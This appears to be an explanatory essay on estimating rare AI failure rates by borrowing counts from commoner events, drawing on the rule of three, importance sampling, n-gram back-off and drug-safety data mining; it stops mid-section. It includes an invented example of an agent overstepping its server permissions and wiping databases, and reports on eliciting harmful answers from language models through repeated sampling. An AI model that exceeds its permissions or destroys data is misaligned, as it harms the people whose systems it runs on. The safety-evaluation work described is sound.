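# Estimating rare AI failures from common events: does back-off from sparse counts transfer?

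## Why rare failures cannot simply be counted

A failure rate is the number of times a system fails divided by the number of times it could have failed. To measure the rate of a common failure, a developer can run the system many times and count. Counting doesn't work for many of the AI failures people worry about most, because they may occur only once in a hundred thousand or a billion uses, and developers want to know about them before release. Surgeons, drug regulators and nuclear engineers faced the same problem long before, as did researchers who needed probabilities for word sequences that none of their texts contained. A common approach is to count a related but more frequent event and use that count to estimate the rate of the rare one. How well this works depends on what the two events have in common.

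### A rate of what?

The same behaviour can have very different rates depending on the denominator. Testers of language models usually count failures per prompt or per rollout, which is one complete run of a model or agent on one input. Companies watching live traffic count per message, per conversation or per user, and nuclear engineers count per year of operation. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These figures describe the condition of users rather than mistakes by the model, but a failure rate would shift in the same way, because people send many messages a week and one is enough to put a user in the count.

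The number of failures per year also depends on how much people use the system. Even an agent that fails in only one rollout out of 10,000 will fail about twice a year at a firm that runs it 50 times a day.

Language models normally draw their answers at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, picking the likeliest next word at every step. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The two rates differ because many of the requests had a small but nonzero elicitation probability, which is the chance that a prompt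 produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once.

### No failures in n trials

A test that turns up no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons about this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was booming and some surgeons were claiming no deaths among their patients. They reminded surgeons of a calculation that statisticians call the rule of three.

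Let p be the true chance of failure in one trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance that n trials all come out clean is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprise. The usual convention sets the threshold of surprise at 5%, so the largest rate still compatible with the record solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

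p ≈ 3/n.

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Any rate above it would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Suppose a safety test consists of 2,000 rollouts, a respectable size, and none of them fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3/2,000, or 1.5 failures per 1,000 uses. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that bound allows up to 15,000 failures a day. A system that never fails would produce the same test result, so this result cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

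Even this ceiling holds only if the trials are independent, resemble real use, and are checked well enough to catch the failures. Tests often break these conditions. For example, 2,000 rewordings of forty prompts are not 2,000 independent trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, tells reviewers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. An automatic grader can also miss failures. If it catches only half of them, the ceiling doubles from 15,000 a day to 30,000.

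The ceiling can also overstate risk. Drug regulators' guidance applies the rule to side effects that no trial participant had and that doctors reported only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make such an effect look more common than it is. In a small trial, 3/n is large however rarely the drug causes the effect.

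### What direct counting costs

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. That is 3,000 trials for a rate of one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. If the true rate is p, 1/p trials will produce one failure on average, but there is about a 37% chance that they produce none.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had this problem with a simulated humanoid they had trained to stand, which fell about once in 110,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, they would have needed more than 300,000 attempts, which is more than they had used to train it. For language models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too small to estimate by plain sampling.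 By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion answers without a failure, and every answer would have to be graded.

Driving is the best-documented case. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve and a half years. Even then, the company would have only an upper bound on the death rate. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, observing 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with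 the same hundred cars.

A decade later, one company has covered roughly the smaller distance. By June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That record includes failures, but it is long enough to provide some evidence about quite severe crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which leaves about three. So counting can work for a fairly rare event if a company can first run the system on public roads for years.

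Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the system that drove many of those miles may not be the one on the road now. Waymo's comparison is also with human crashes on surface streets. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into an active construction closure, and a long record on city streets is little help in estimating how often that happens.

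Statisticians would call the freeway closure a separate configuration, meaning a set of conditions under which one counts events. A configuration can be a type of road, a drug paired with a side effect, or a model paired with a type of prompt. The more closely a configuration matches the case of interest, the fewer examples it contains. This shortage is acute for AI developers, whose tests may cover thousands of examples while deployment brings billions of queries a day.

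### Borrowing from commoner events

If a test produces no failures and no more trials can be run, any sharper estimate needs information from outside the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the probability of events that have not yet happened, argues for using such information openly. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", partly because a deliberately cautious figure such as 3/n, where n is the number of trials, can mislead when someone later uses it in a calculation as though it were an estimate.

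Back-off is one way to bring in outside information. It means using counts from a simpler configuration with plenty of data when the detailed one has too few. The method comes from statistical language processing, where a program estimates the probability of a word given the words before it. Suppose the program has to estimate the chance that "overheated" follows "the third reactor", but its texts contain "the third reactor" twice or not at all. It then uses the counts for the shorter sequence "reactor", which has many examples. When back-off is applied to failures, the target event is the rare failure whose rate someone wants to estimate, and the proxy event is the more common event they count instead. This relies on a shared-structure assumption, which is that whatever they borrow from the proxy also holds for the target. A language program can check that assumption against more text, but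 there may be no data to check it against for catastrophes.

Estimators use proxies in three ways, and these ask for different amounts of shared structure.

- Substitution takes the proxy's rate as the estimate of the target's rate. A tester with too few rollouts of a new model might simply quote the old model's failure rate.
- Scaling multiplies the proxy's rate by a link factor, or extends a fitted trend. In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, researchers at that AI company measured the riskiest prompts among some 900 and extended the trend to predict the riskiest among 90,000.
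- Guided sampling uses the proxy only to decide where to look, then counts real target events and corrects for the skewed search. Uesato and colleagues used falls by earlier, clumsier versions of their humanoid to pick dangerous starting poses, and then counted the falls of the finished one.

### The part that proxy data cannot show

Any target event either comes with the proxy event or comes without it. That gives an identity which holds whatever the two events are:

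P(failure) = P(proxy) × P(failure given proxy) + P(failure without proxy).

The last term is the probability that the failure happens and the proxy does not.

In an invented example, an agent with access to a company's servers slightly oversteps its permissions in 1 of every 100 rollouts. In 1 of every 1,000 of those rollouts, it goes on to wipe a database, so this route contributes 1 wiped database per 100,000 rollouts. The agent also wipes databases without overstepping first, by mistaking the live copy for the test copy, in 4 of every 100,000 rollouts. Adding the two routes gives a true rate of 5 in 100,000.

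A tester who counts small oversteps can estimate their rate, 1 in 100, after a few thousand rollouts. Those counts contain no information about the 1 in 1,000 chance that an overstep leads to a wiped database, so that figure has to come from another system, an expert's judgement or a guess. They also contain no information about the 4 in 100,000 rollouts that wipe a database without a small overstep. That rate could be zero or 40 in 100,000, and the number of oversteps would be the same. If a developer trained the agent out of every small overstep, the proxy would fall to zero, but four fifths of the database wipes would still happen.

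How much is missed this way depends on coverage, the share of the target's ways of failing that also appear in the borrowed data. Here the proxy covers one of the two ways of failing, which accounts for only a fifth of the failures.

Sometimes the proxy is a failure of a different system, so no single rollout can contain both events. The identity still applies if we define the proxy event as receiving an input on which the other system fails. The last term then covers failures on inputs that the other system handles well.

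Substitution uses the proxy's rate as the failure rate. This assumes that every proxy event leads to a failure and that no failure occurs without the proxy, or that the errors from these two assumptions cancel. Scaling estimates P(failure given proxy) instead of setting it to one, but multiplying by that estimate alone still leaves out failures that occur without the proxy. Guided sampling can include those failures because it counts target events directly, but only if the search still visits cases where the proxy is absent.

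### Importance sampling

The standard way to correct a skewed search is importance sampling. The tester draws trials from a distribution in which the target event is common, and weights each draw by how likely it was under the original distribution. With c equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n trials is

The estimate is (1/n) × the sum of w × c over the n draws, where w = (probability of the draw in ordinary use) / (probability of the draw in the skewed search).

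Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is of some odd kind, and the model fails on 2% of odd prompts and never on the rest. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. A thousand ordinary trials would contain about one odd prompt and almost certainly no failure. Suppose the tester instead draws odd prompts half the time. A thousand trials now include about 500 odd prompts and about 10 failures. Each odd prompt was 500 times more likely to be drawn in this test than in ordinary use, so the tester counts each failure as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. The 10 failures add up to 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 trials gives the true rate of 2 in 100,000.

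Researchers can also sample things other than prompts. Uesato and colleagues skewed the starting poses of their humanoid, and Angell and colleagues skew the answers by drawing them from a deliberately less safe version of the model. In both cases, the estimates average out to the true rate as long as the skewed sampling gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

Giving regular prompts some chance of being tested may not be enough. Suppose the model also fails on 1 in 100,000 of them. Regular prompts are so numerous that this raises the true rate to about 3 in 100,000, with a third of the failures now coming from regular prompts. In about 199 runs out of 200, the tester's 500 regular prompts include no such failure, and the estimate stays near 2 in 100,000. In the remaining run, one failure appears with a weight of about 2 instead of 0.002, and the estimate rises to about 67 times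 the true rate. The average over all runs is still exactly right, but that is little help to a tester who can do only one run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the skewed search is finding plenty of failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples the estimate will often be too low. If the tester had left out regular prompts altogether, every run would have given an estimate near 2 in 100,000, with no sign that a third of the failures was missing.

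## Language processing: falling back to shorter word sequences

Speech researchers developed back-off in the 1980s, and language is still the best place to test it, because researchers can usually check estimates based on shorter word sequences against additional text.

A speech recogniser of that period scored a sentence on how well it fitted the sound and how likely anyone was to say it. It estimated that likelihood from counts of short word sequences. A model of word pairs estimates the chance of each word from the word before it, and a model of triples uses the two words before it. But most possible sequences never appear in the text being counted. Church and Gale (1989), in *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, counted pairs in 44 million words of Associated Press news. The articles used about 400,000 different words, so there were 160 billion possible pairs, and the text contained only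 a tiny fraction of them.

Chen and Goodman (1998) point out in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* that a speech recogniser can never output a sentence with an estimated probability of zero, however clear the recording.

Smoothing is any adjustment of raw counts that gives unseen events a probability above zero. The obvious method is to add one to every count, including the zeros. *Statistical Inference*, a textbook chapter on word-sequence models, applies this to half of the Associated Press text. Adding one puts 46.5% of the probability on word pairs that never appeared in that half, though such pairs made up only about 9% of the other half. There are so many billions of unseen pairs that even a tiny allowance for each adds up to far too much. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, warn that simple fixes of this sort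 can be "wildly inaccurate".

### Good–Turing estimation

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a better method as part of the wartime effort to break the German Enigma ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. It uses the number of things that appeared exactly once to estimate the chance of seeing something that has not appeared before.

Suppose a text contains N word pairs, counting repeats. Take out one pair at a time and check whether the rest of the text still contains it. The rest will lack it only if the pair appeared once. So if N_1 pairs appeared once, N_1 of the N removals produce a pair that is new to the remaining text. The next pair in a longer text is in much the same position as the pair just taken out, which gives

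chance that the next pair is new ≈ N_1 / N.

The same trick corrects the counts of pairs that did appear. A pair with r + 1 copies in the full text has r copies left once one of them is out. There are N_{r+1} such pairs, with (r + 1) × N_{r+1} copies between them. Sharing those copies among the N_r pairs that have a count of r gives the adjusted count

r* = (r + 1) × N_{r+1} / N_r.

Dividing r* by N turns it into a probability. The table below does the calculation for an invented text of 1,000 word pairs.

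| Times seen (r) | Number of such pairs (N_r) | Adjusted count (r*) | Share of the count kept (r*/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 × 60/200 = 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 × 30/60 = 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 × 18/30 = 2.4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 18 | (needs the next row) | |

A pair that appeared once now counts as 0.6 of an appearance. The chance that the next pair is new is 200/1,000, or 20%.

Church and Gale checked the method against a direct count. They split their text into two halves of 22 million words, applied the formula to the first half and counted word pairs in the second. Pairs that appeared once in the first half appeared 0.448 times on average in the second, and the formula gave 0.446. For pairs that appeared twice, the estimate and the count were both 1.26. The formula also implied that 2,053,146 of the pairs in the second half would be absent from the first, and 2,046,125 were, an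 error of about a third of one percent.

It helped that the two halves were as alike as possible. Church and Gale put alternate pairs into alternate halves, after finding that a split by half-year produced "two quite different samples" of the same agency's news. *N-gram Language Models*, another textbook chapter, gives a more extreme example, comparing a model trained on Shakespeare with one trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences they generate share almost no phrases, and neither model would be much use for predicting the other's text.

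The formula also fails at high counts. No pair appears more often than the most common one, so for that pair N_{r+1} is zero and the formula gives it a probability of zero. In practice, people use the formula only for low counts, or first fit a smooth curve through the N_r, as Gale and Sampson do.

### New types of failure in an audit

A safety audit can use the same formula with types of failure in place of word pairs. If a developer sorts the failures in 10,000 agent transcripts into types, and 12 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next transcript shows a new type is about 12 in 10,000. The 10,000 includes transcripts with no failures. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses the formula in this form, for searches in which only some of the items are interesting.

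This number covers failures that nobody thought to list in advance, which most tests don't. But it is a single total for all unseen types, so it would be 12 in 10,000 whether the next new type was a misnamed file or a wiped database. The formula also adds nothing for a failure that the developer can already name. If none of the 10,000 transcripts contains a wiped database, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 for the rate of database wipes, which is lower than the total for all unseen types.

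The total also depends on how narrowly the developer defines each type. If "deleted a log file" and "deleted a settings file" each appeared once, merging them into "deleted a file" turns two types seen once into one type seen twice. The estimate then falls from 12 to 10 in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The estimate is also subject to chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same idea to facts that appear only once in a chatbot's training data, cites a bound that holds for any distribution. In a sample of N, the probability that the true chance of something new differs from its average by more than ε in a given direction is at most exp(−Nε²). For 10,000 transcripts and 95% confidence, counting both directions, ε is about 0.019, or sixteen times the estimate of 0.0012. A developer who needs a firm ceiling therefore can't simply quote 12 in 10,000,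 although the actual error will usually be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) built a tighter bound for this use. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions in which coding agents worked on public software projects. A language model identified and described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 types. They simulated audits by drawing sessions at random from this fixed pool, so they knew the true chance of a new type at every step. That chance fell slowly from around 15% to below 10%.

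Their new bound stays valid however often a developer checks it. An ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing at the first low reading, because the developer will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. The new bound held at every check in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated audits, against a target of 95%. It took 3,045 sessions on average to drop below 10%.

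The statistics work, but the result is modest. After about 3,000 sessions, a developer could be fairly sure that fewer than one session in ten would bring a new type of failure. Li and colleagues also point out that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. Sampling cannot put an upper bound on the harm from a failure too rare for any feasible test to catch.

### Katz's back-off

Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all unseen word sequences but gives no way to divide it among them. Chen and Goodman give the example of a text in which neither "the" nor "thou" follows "burnish". The formula makes both equally likely as the next word, though "the" is obviously more likely.

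Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data*, a short paper from IBM's speech group, divides the total by falling back to a shorter sequence. Write h for the preceding words (the history), w for the next word and c for a count. The estimate is

P(w after h) = d × c(h w) / c(h), if w has followed h in the text;

P(w after h) = α(h) × P(w after a shorter h), if it has not.

Here d is the discount, the share of the count that Good–Turing keeps (last column of the table above). The back-off weight α(h) scales the borrowed probabilities so that the probabilities of all words that could follow h add up to one. If the shorter history has no examples either, the program shortens it again, until it reaches the word's plain frequency.

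Suppose "reactor" appears 10 times in the invented text. The next word is "was" three times, "core" three times, "building" twice, and "vessel" and "tripped" once each. With the discounts, those counts become 2.4, 2.4, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 7.5. The remaining 2.5 out of 10, or 25% of the probability, goes to words that never follow "reactor" in the text.

"Overheated" is one of them. It makes up 4 of the 1,000 words in the text, so its plain frequency is 0.004. The five words that have followed "reactor" make up 5% of the text, and all the other words make up the other 95%. To spread 25% of the probability over those other words, the program multiplies each one's plain frequency by α = 0.25/0.95, or about 0.263. The chance of "overheated" after "reactor" is then 0.263 × 0.004, or about 1 in 950.

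In the terms used for failures, this is scaling, where the plain frequency of "overheated" is the proxy's rate and α is the link factor. It works smoothly because Katz didn't have to guess α. Good–Turing gives the total probability of unseen words, and α follows because all the probabilities must add up to one. In the earlier example of the agent that oversteps its permissions, nothing comparable determines the chance that an overstep leads to a wiped database.

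Katz refined the method by trusting any count above five or so and discounting only the smaller ones. He trained the model on about 750,000 words of office correspondence and tested it on 100 sentences, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. With word triples, Katz's model scored 88, against 89 and 91 for two rival methods. The differences are small, and Katz's main claim was that back-off did at least as well and was much easier to build. He also found that discarding every sequence that appeared only once did no harm. He described Turing's formula as an empirical Bayes estimator, which relates smoothing to partial pooling, where each group's estimate is pulled towards the average of related groups.

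Back-off can go wrong when there is plenty of data. Suppose "the" appears 50,000 times in a text and "of" never follows it. Because "of" is so common, back-off gives it a larger share of the leftover probability than almost any other unseen word. Yet after 50,000 opportunities, its absence is strong evidence that the pair is ungrammatical. *Statistical Inference* calls this kind of gap a "grammatical zero". A tester can make the same mistake when estimating failure rates. If a model has not failed in 50,000 independent rollouts, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 on its failure rate, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 borrowed from a broader family of models is no longer believable.

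### The wrong count to fall back on

Even a large count can mislead when it is borrowed for a different context. In a text about California, "Francisco" may be very common, but almost every occurrence comes straight after "San". Its high count is therefore little evidence of how often it follows other words. Katz's method would still make it a fairly likely guess after any word it has never followed.

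Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney proposed a different count in 1995. When their method falls back to single words, it ignores how often a word appears and uses the number of different words that come before it:

P(w) = (number of different words seen before w) / (number of different word pairs in the text).

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing* why this is the right quantity. Every word pair in a text was new the first time it appeared, so the number of different words before w is the number of times w has appeared in a new context. The program falls back only when it has to estimate the chance of w appearing in another new context.

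If "Francisco" appears 500 times, always after "San", and "glasses" appears 100 times, after 60 different words, plain frequency makes "Francisco" five times as likely as "glasses" in a new context. Kneser and Ney instead count how many different words each word follows, which makes "glasses" sixty times as likely as "Francisco". Chen and Goodman compared the main smoothing methods on several text collections and many training set sizes. Their own variant of Kneser–Ney consistently beat all the others.

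Counts in failure logs can be misleading in the same way. An agent might have deleted the wrong files 500 times, but only at one customer, whose folder was oddly arranged. The number of customers who have had the problem is a better guide to a new customer's risk than the total of 500.

### Which word does a phrase belong to?

In 1995 Michael Collins and James Brooks applied back-off, which had been used in speech recognition, to grammar. In "joined the board as a nonexecutive director", the phrase "as a nonexecutive director" goes with the verb "joined", while in "joined the board of a bank", "of a bank" goes with the noun "board". Because the grammar allows both, a program that analyses sentences has to choose between the verb and the noun every time such a phrase comes up.

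Collins and Brooks (1995), in *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model*, reduced each case to four words: the verb, the noun after it, the preposition and the noun inside the phrase. The example becomes *joined, board, as, director*. They trained on 20,801 cases from the *Wall Street Journal*, each marked with the right answer, and tested on 3,097 more. About 95% of the four-word combinations in the test did not appear in the training data.

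Their program looks for training cases with the same four words and takes the majority answer. If there are none, it pools all the cases that share three of the words, then two, then only the preposition. If even the preposition is new, it chooses the noun.

| Words matched | Test cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 148 | 90.5% |
| Three | 764 | 90.1% |
| Two | 1,965 | 82.7% |
| Preposition only | 216 | 71.8% |
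| None (choose the noun) | 4 | 100% |
| All cases | 3,097 | 84.1% |

Standardizing the words, such as by replacing every four-digit number with a marker for a year, raised overall accuracy to 84.5%. Always choosing the noun would have scored 59.0%, and choosing the most common answer for each preposition would have scored 72.2%. Human experts who saw only the four words scored 88.2%.

When a program falls back to a shorter word sequence, it drops the most distant word first. Collins and Brooks used four words from different parts of a sentence, which have no such natural order, so they had to find out which ones to keep. They kept the preposition at every level. In separate tests on a development set, predictions from triples that included it were right 88% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% for the one triple without it. The simpler configuration has to keep whatever drives the outcome,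 which in this case they could identify by experiment.

They were surprised by how much the small counts mattered. When they ignored every combination that appeared fewer than five times, accuracy on the same untidied data fell from 84.1% to 81.6%. Without those counts, the program fell back to shorter combinations more often and decided 936 cases by the preposition alone, up from 216.

This seems at odds with Katz's finding that sequences seen once could be dropped. Collins and Brooks acknowledge that raw estimates from such small counts are notoriously bad in word prediction. If a combination has appeared once, with the phrase attached to the noun, the estimated chance of noun attachment is 100%, which is not a believable probability. But Collins and Brooks only needed to know whether the chance was above or below 50%, and a single example is often enough for that.

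### Sentences with two or three phrases

Sentences often contain more than one such phrase, and each extra phrase adds words, which makes exact matches rarer. In *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases*, Merlo, Crocker and Berthouzoz (1997) used data from sentences with one phrase to help resolve those with more. Their collection had 19,963 cases with one phrase, 4,683 with two and 907 with three, while the number of possible structures rises from 2 to 5 to 14.

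For a sentence with two prepositional phrases, the program uses five words: the verb, the noun after it, the first preposition, the noun in the first phrase and the second preposition. It then tries up to four steps, stopping at the first that finds any data.

1. Find training sentences with all five words in common, and choose the structure that most of them have.
2. Pool the sentences that share four of the words, including both prepositions.
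3. Pool the sentences that share three of the words, again including both prepositions.
4. Give up on two-phrase sentences, and build an answer from the one-phrase data.

Merlo and colleagues give the example "extend its involvement with the service for at least five years". If the program reaches the fourth step, it breaks the sentence into choices it can make using the one-phrase data. It chooses whether "with" attaches to "extend" or "involvement", whether "for" attaches to "extend" or "service", and whether "for" attaches to "extend" or "involvement". If the answers are "involvement", "extend" and "extend", then "with the service" attaches to "involvement" and "for at least five years" attaches to "extend", which is the right reading. If the program had chosen the noun over the verb in both comparisons for "for", it would have picked the noun with more supporting examples. Merlo and colleagues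 offer that tie-break only as a first approximation.

With three phrases, the program first tries to match the words of the whole sentence. If that fails, it places the first two phrases as above and uses the one-phrase data to place the third.

| Phrases | Cases collected | Accuracy on test cases | Always choosing the commonest structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19,963 | 84.3% | 61.2% |
| Two | 4,683 | 69.6% | 29.8% |
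| Three | 907 | 43.6% | 18.5% |

Accuracy was bound to fall as sentences gained phrases, because each phrase is another chance for error. If the program had an independent 84.3% chance of getting each phrase right, it would get two phrases right about 71% of the time and three about 60%. The actual result is close to this rough estimate for two phrases and well below it for three, though the three-phrase result comes from only 94 test sentences and could be off by ten percentage points either way.

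The borrowed data did its work at the last step, and the results look weaker there.

| Where the answer came from | Two phrases | Three phrases |
|---|---|---|
| All words matched | 35 of 36 correct | 1 of 1 |
| One word dropped | 54 of 61 | 1 of 1 |
| Two words dropped | 161 of 232 | 3 of 3 |
| Borrowed from sentences with fewer phrases | 73 of 135 | 36 of 89 |

For two phrases, accuracy falls from 97% with a full match to 54% with borrowed data. For three phrases, almost every answer was borrowed, and 40% of those were right. The 54% and 40% are well above the 29.8% and 18.5% from always choosing the most common structure, but those baselines cover all the sentences. The sentences that reached the last step had words that matched nothing at the earlier steps, so they may have been harder. A fairer comparison would score the most common structure on the same 135 and 89 sentences, but Merlo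 and colleagues don't report that.

### Checking the shared structure

The shared-structure assumption is that a preposition behaves much the same wherever it stands in the sentence. If "for" tends to attach to the verb when it opens the first phrase, it should do so in the second and third phrases too. Merlo and colleagues tested this before relying on it, by predicting whether each of 25,949 phrases in first, second and third position went with the verb or with the nearest noun. They got 74.5% right using the preposition alone and 75.0% when they added its position, a difference of 104 correct answers.

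They concluded that position made little difference. They also warned that they had scored the predictions on the same data that supplied the counts, so the figures show only a trend. Scoring this way tends to overstate how well the more detailed model performs, so the tiny gain from position seems to be stronger evidence for their conclusion.

However, the share of prepositional phrases that attached to the nearest noun rose from 60.2% in first position to 65.0% in second and 75.1% in third. Merlo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that prepositions that tend to attach to nouns are more common in later positions.

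Such a shift could be large enough. Suppose there were only two prepositions, "of", which goes with the nearest noun 98% of the time, and "in", which does so 40% of the time. If "of" begins 35% of first phrases and 60% of third phrases, the overall share that goes with the nearest noun rises from about 60% to about 75%, even though the rate for each preposition stays the same. The borrowed rates would then be correct for each preposition, and anyone who knew the new mix could recalculate the total. But Merlo and colleagues only proposed that the mix changes and did not test it directly.

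Their check could also have missed a real change. If "for" went with the nearest noun 55% of the time in first position and 90% of the time in third, the best guess would be the noun in both positions, so telling the program the position would not produce any more correct answers. A check that scores choices detects a change in the rate only when the rate crosses 50%.

That was enough for their purposes, but it would have worked less well for estimating the rate itself. Applying the first-position figure to third phrases gives an estimate that 39.8% go with the verb, when the true share is 24.9%. The estimate is 1.6 times the true share, even though both figures come from the same collection of text.

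### Choosing an answer and estimating a rate

Collins and Brooks's program chooses the noun whenever the estimated chance of noun attachment is at least 50%. If the true chance is 60%, estimates of 51% and 100% lead to the same answer. Merlo and colleagues' program likewise only had to rank the right structure first. Both programs' accuracy figures are evidence that borrowed counts can be used to pick the most likely option, but they provide very little evidence about how close the estimated probabilities were to the true ones.

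This difference is very large for rare failures. Suppose a model fails in 1 out of 1,000 rollouts, and one tester estimates the failure rate at 1 in 10 while another estimates it at 1 in a million. If they only had to predict whether each rollout would fail, both would always predict that it wouldn't, and both would be right 99.9% of the time. But the first tester's estimate of the rate is 100 times too high, and the second's is 1,000 times too low.

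*Statistical Inference* trains several models on Jane Austen's novels and tests them on a clause from *Persuasion*, "she was inferior to both sisters". A crude model of word pairs, which adds half a count to every possible pair, gives the clause a probability of about 7 in 10^20. This is more than 500 times lower than the estimate from single-word frequencies, and the chapter treats it as a poor estimate. But the pair model correctly ranks the clause far above "inferior to was both she sisters", while single-word frequencies give the two the same probability.

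Engineers who need only a ranking sometimes use scores that aren't probabilities. *N-gram Language Models* describes one such method, called "stupid backoff", which leaves out the discounts and multiplies by a fixed 0.4 each time it drops a word. The scores don't add up to one, so they can't be read as rates, but they still rank likely words above unlikely ones.

Guided sampling also needs a proxy only to rank prompts. A tester who uses common failures to decide which prompts to try first can tolerate scores that are wrong by a factor of a hundred, provided that the dangerous prompts still rank near the top and the others keep some chance of being tested. With substitution or scaling, an error of that size carries directly into the estimate.

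## Drug safety: pooled side-effect counts and a misleading proxy

Drug regulators have the same shortage of examples as the builders of early speech recognisers. Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect that a drug has harmed someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 770,000 such reports in 2013.

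*Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), by the statistician William DuMouchel, describes a method for searching these reports that is now known as the gamma-Poisson shrinker. The paper's data form a table of 1,398 drugs by 952 effects, and each cell holds the number of reports that mention both the drug and the effect. The counts in the 1.33 million cells add up to 4.9 million, an average of almost four per cell, but most cells contain 0 or 1.

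The reports don't show how many people took a drug, because people who take it without trouble don't report it. DuMouchel therefore could not estimate how often a drug causes a side effect. Instead, he estimated how much more often the drug and the effect are reported together than they would be by chance. *Data Mining at FDA* warns that such an association is only statistical and cannot be read as a measure of risk.

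### The expected count

If a drug and an effect had nothing to do with each other, the number of reports mentioning both would depend only on how common each one is:

expected count E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the effect) / all reports.

Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 name a blood-pressure drug and 500 name liver failure. The expected count is 2,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 1. If five reports name both, the ratio of observed to expected is 5.

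This is a form of back-off in which the row and column totals are the simpler configurations. They give an initial estimate, and the cell's own count determines how far to move from it.

The totals come from people who took other drugs, because everyone in the database took at least one drug. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, describe this group as the best available substitute for a proper control group. However, this substitute can hide a real side effect. If many other drugs in the database also cause liver failure, the expected count rises, which lowers the ratio for the blood-pressure drug.

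### Fitting a prior to the whole table

The raw ratio is very unstable when the expected count is small. *Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM* (2023) works through reports on products such as dietary supplements, using free software introduced in *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017). One product, listed as "11 unspecified vitamins", appeared in a single report, which also contained the only mention of the effect "cardiac function test". There were 3,356 reports in total, so the expected count is 1 × 1 / 3,356, or about 0.0003. The observed count is 1, which makes the ratio 3,356.

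A Bayesian analyst deals with this by starting from a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for the true ratio before seeing the cell's count. The simplest version uses a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with an average of 1. If N is the observed count, the estimate becomes

(N + α) / (E + α).

The effect is the same as adding α to both the observed and expected numbers of reports. Tan and colleagues give the example of one report where 0.01 were expected. The raw ratio is 100, but with α = 0.5 the estimate is 1.5/0.51, or 2.94.

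The answer depends heavily on α. With α = 0.1, the same cell gives 1.1/0.11 = 10. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) notes that α strongly affects how many false alarms the method raises and how many real effects it catches.

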